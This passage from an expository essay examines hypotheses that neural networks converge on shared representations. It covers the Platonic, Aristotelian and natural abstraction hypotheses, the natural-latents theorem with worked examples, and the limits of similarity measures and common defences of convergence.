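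| Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis | which inputs are near one another | at a stated neighbourhood size, overlap stops rising with capability while it is still low | any change in distances that leaves the neighbours in place |
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | high-level concepts | capable systems predict the same parts of the world well but lack a concept that summarises what those parts share | any encoding of the concept, and extra concepts in one model |

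The claims run only roughly from strongest to weakest because they concern different levels. For example, two networks with identical distances can still use different circuits.

Shi and colleagues' theorem about two contrastive objectives comes closest to contradicting the Platonic hypothesis in principle, because the objectives produce different distances even with unlimited data. Huh and colleagues could avoid the conflict by restricting the hypothesis to the family of learners in their derivation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that representations can't converge to the supposed endpoint, the probability distribution of events in the world, because it is not a representation. This is a fair criticism of the general statement, but it is less damaging to the version based on pointwise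 mutual information, which specifies similarities that researchers could compare with a model's.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. They had found neurons that detect curves in four image classifiers with different architectures, but called their evidence anecdotal. To prove the claim, they wrote, researchers would have to show that many models form the same feature, not just correlated ones. A fur detector and a dog-body detector, for example, are correlated because they respond to many of the same photographs. Researchers would then have to find matching features in several layers and show that similar weights connect them.

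*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that language models in the Qwen family use a consistent circuit to compare numbers, with a few localised attention heads. In models from other families, the relevant information appears much earlier and is spread over more components. This contradicts the strictest form of universality, but Olah and colleagues also considered an intermediate case in which only some findings transfer between models. That weaker version is compatible with almost any result unless it specifies a minimum share of features or circuits that must match.

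The Aristotelian hypothesis has a similar gap, since the same image and text models could support or contradict it depending on the neighbourhood size.

### When two models must share a concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis tolerates the most divergence, but its proponents have proved a theorem about when two models must share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable of its own, called a latent. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

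- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither part gives any more information about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

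The theorem states that if one latent M satisfies mediation and another latent Λ satisfies redundancy, then M determines Λ. The reason is simple in the exact case:

1. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Λ therefore has just one value for each value of M.

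If the first agent's latent is natural and the second agent's latent satisfies mediation, the second latent determines the first. If both are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, because the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once M is known, and ε_red the most uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part. The remaining uncertainty about Λ, given M, is then

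H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The majority in the first batch can usually be inferred from the second, but an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits remains, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bias therefore determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts increases, so they recommend grouping observations. For 1,000 rolls of a die, two groups of 500 give a much better bound than 1,000 separate parts.

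The guarantee can also be empty. Suppose X₁ is a photograph of an animal and X₂ is its caption, and both always reveal the species. Half of the photographs show a beach and half show a garden, but only half of the captions mention the place.

- The species alone satisfies redundancy but not mediation, since a caption that mentions the beach gives information about the photograph beyond the species.
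- The species and the place together satisfy mediation but not redundancy, since half of the captions omit the place. ε_red is 0.5 bits, so the bound is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty there is about two equally likely places.

Any latent that satisfies mediation must therefore determine the species but need not determine the place. One model could represent every beach, while another represents only the beaches that captions mention. No exact natural latent exists in this example, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that many real distributions lack even an approximate one.

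### What the theorem leaves open

Two models can encode even an exact natural latent differently. One could represent temperature in degrees, while the other uses its logarithm or an arbitrary code for each temperature. Distances and nearest neighbours could then differ between the models. Either model could also represent much that the other doesn't.

The result also depends on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two thermometers in a room each show the temperature plus a small random error. If X₁ and X₂ are the two readings, the temperature is approximately a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the average of the readings and the difference between them, redundancy fails, because the difference contains no information about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on a division, and usually picture parts that are separate in space or time. This is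 reasonable for two portions of gas, but it is less clear what the parts should be for a collection of text.

The theorem is about variables in a probabilistic model, and a trained network may predict well without having activations that correspond to those variables. Wentworth and Lorell give only an intuitive argument that systems with limited capacity to pass on information will tend to represent natural latents. They also assume that both agents make the same predictions about the same parts. An image model trained without text makes no predictions about captions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a comparison between it and a language model.

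Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' results as evidence that networks converge on common internal representations. But similarity scores don't measure mediation or redundancy. If two networks each have ten uncorrelated directions of equal variance and share only one of them, their linear CKA with unlimited inputs is 0.1, even if the shared direction represents a perfect natural latent.

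A more direct test would have four steps:

1. Choose two parts of the input, such as the left and right halves of a photograph, and a candidate set of features from one network.
2. Check whether each half alone is enough to predict the features.
3. Check whether the halves still give information about each other once the features are known.
4. Try to predict the features from the second network's activations.

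Step 3 is the hardest. The halves of a photograph share lighting, colours and many other details, so a single concept such as "dog" can't account for everything they have in common. For step 2, *Calculating natural latents via resampling* gives a weaker condition that may be more practical. It requires only that each part give about as much information about the latent as all the parts together.

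It is also unclear how many systems must share a concept. *Abstractions are not Natural* quotes a summary of the hypothesis under which "a wide variety of cognitive systems" should converge. Unless the hypothesis's defenders say which systems this includes, they can treat any system that lacks the concept as an exception.

### "Today's models are not capable enough"

Huh and colleagues expect weak models to differ, so divergence between small or inaccurate networks doesn't count against their hypothesis. This qualification is fair if they also predict how the divergence should shrink as models improve.

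A falling distance between models' representations doesn't show that the distance is approaching zero. Suppose two families of models start 0.50 apart, and three successive tenfold increases in size reduce the distance to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.325. Each reduction is half the previous one, so if the pattern continues, the distance will approach 0.30. Four sizes are too few to establish such a limit, but a longer series could.

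The defence makes the hypothesis untestable if the capability required for convergence is raised each time a stronger model still differs. It is circular if capability is itself measured by agreement with other models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with an image model had levelled off, so anyone who expects stronger language models to agree more should say how much more, on which inputs and by which measure.

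### "The differing parts don't matter for the task"

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* offers some support for this defence. In pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features were typically enough to reach 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. The other features may still be useful, though, because a network can have several sets of features that are each nearly sufficient.

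The defence is fair if removing the differing parts leaves performance unchanged on a range of inputs chosen in advance. That range has to include more than the ordinary test set, which would not have revealed the differences between McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT.

The defence that models converge on what matters is circular if "what matters" means "what other models share", because then no difference could matter. Even when the defence succeeds, it supports only the claim that models share a core. The Platonic hypothesis is about the similarities between all inputs, including similarities that a particular task doesn't need.

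### "Different data or objectives pose different problems"

We can't expect two models to agree on information that only one of them received, so the weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis allows for a limit on agreement. This qualification is fair if researchers can estimate the limit without using the models' agreement. For example, people could answer questions about a photograph from its caption alone, which would show some of what the caption leaves out. If researchers instead infer the limit from the agreement they observe, any level of agreement will count as the maximum possible.

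Divergence between models trained with different objectives is harder to reconcile with the convergence claims. Under both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypothesis, as stated in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, networks converge when trained "with different objectives on different data and modalities". The difference in objective may be the cause of the divergence, but a hypothesis that makes an exception for it is narrower than either of these.

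This defence doesn't apply to models that differ only in their random seed. The strongest evidence against convergence would therefore come from large, general-purpose models trained with the same data and objective but different seeds, if the differences between them affected their behaviour on inputs chosen in advance. The language models that van der Wal and colleagues trained come close, but a defender of convergence can still reply that they are too small.

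### Agreement that reveals little about the world

The opposite worry is that models agree because they have similar training data and designs, whether or not they represent the world accurately.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment alone can't show what models represent. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog or a badly lit horse" and is always right. Two networks that both confuse the animals this way would have similar representations, and their shared mistake could even increase their similarity score.

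Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They recommend studying what role a representation plays in a task and how later parts of the network use it. Their argument shows only that one can't infer from the models' agreement that the models represent reality, and it doesn't suggest that the models differ.

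Researchers can test some of the alternative explanations. Comparing untrained networks shows how much agreement comes from the architecture and the inputs. Comparing models trained on separately collected data with little overlap shows whether agreement depends on shared examples. The influence of people, who choose what to photograph and write about, is harder to rule out. Even models trained on separate collections may agree because they have converged on the world as people record it.
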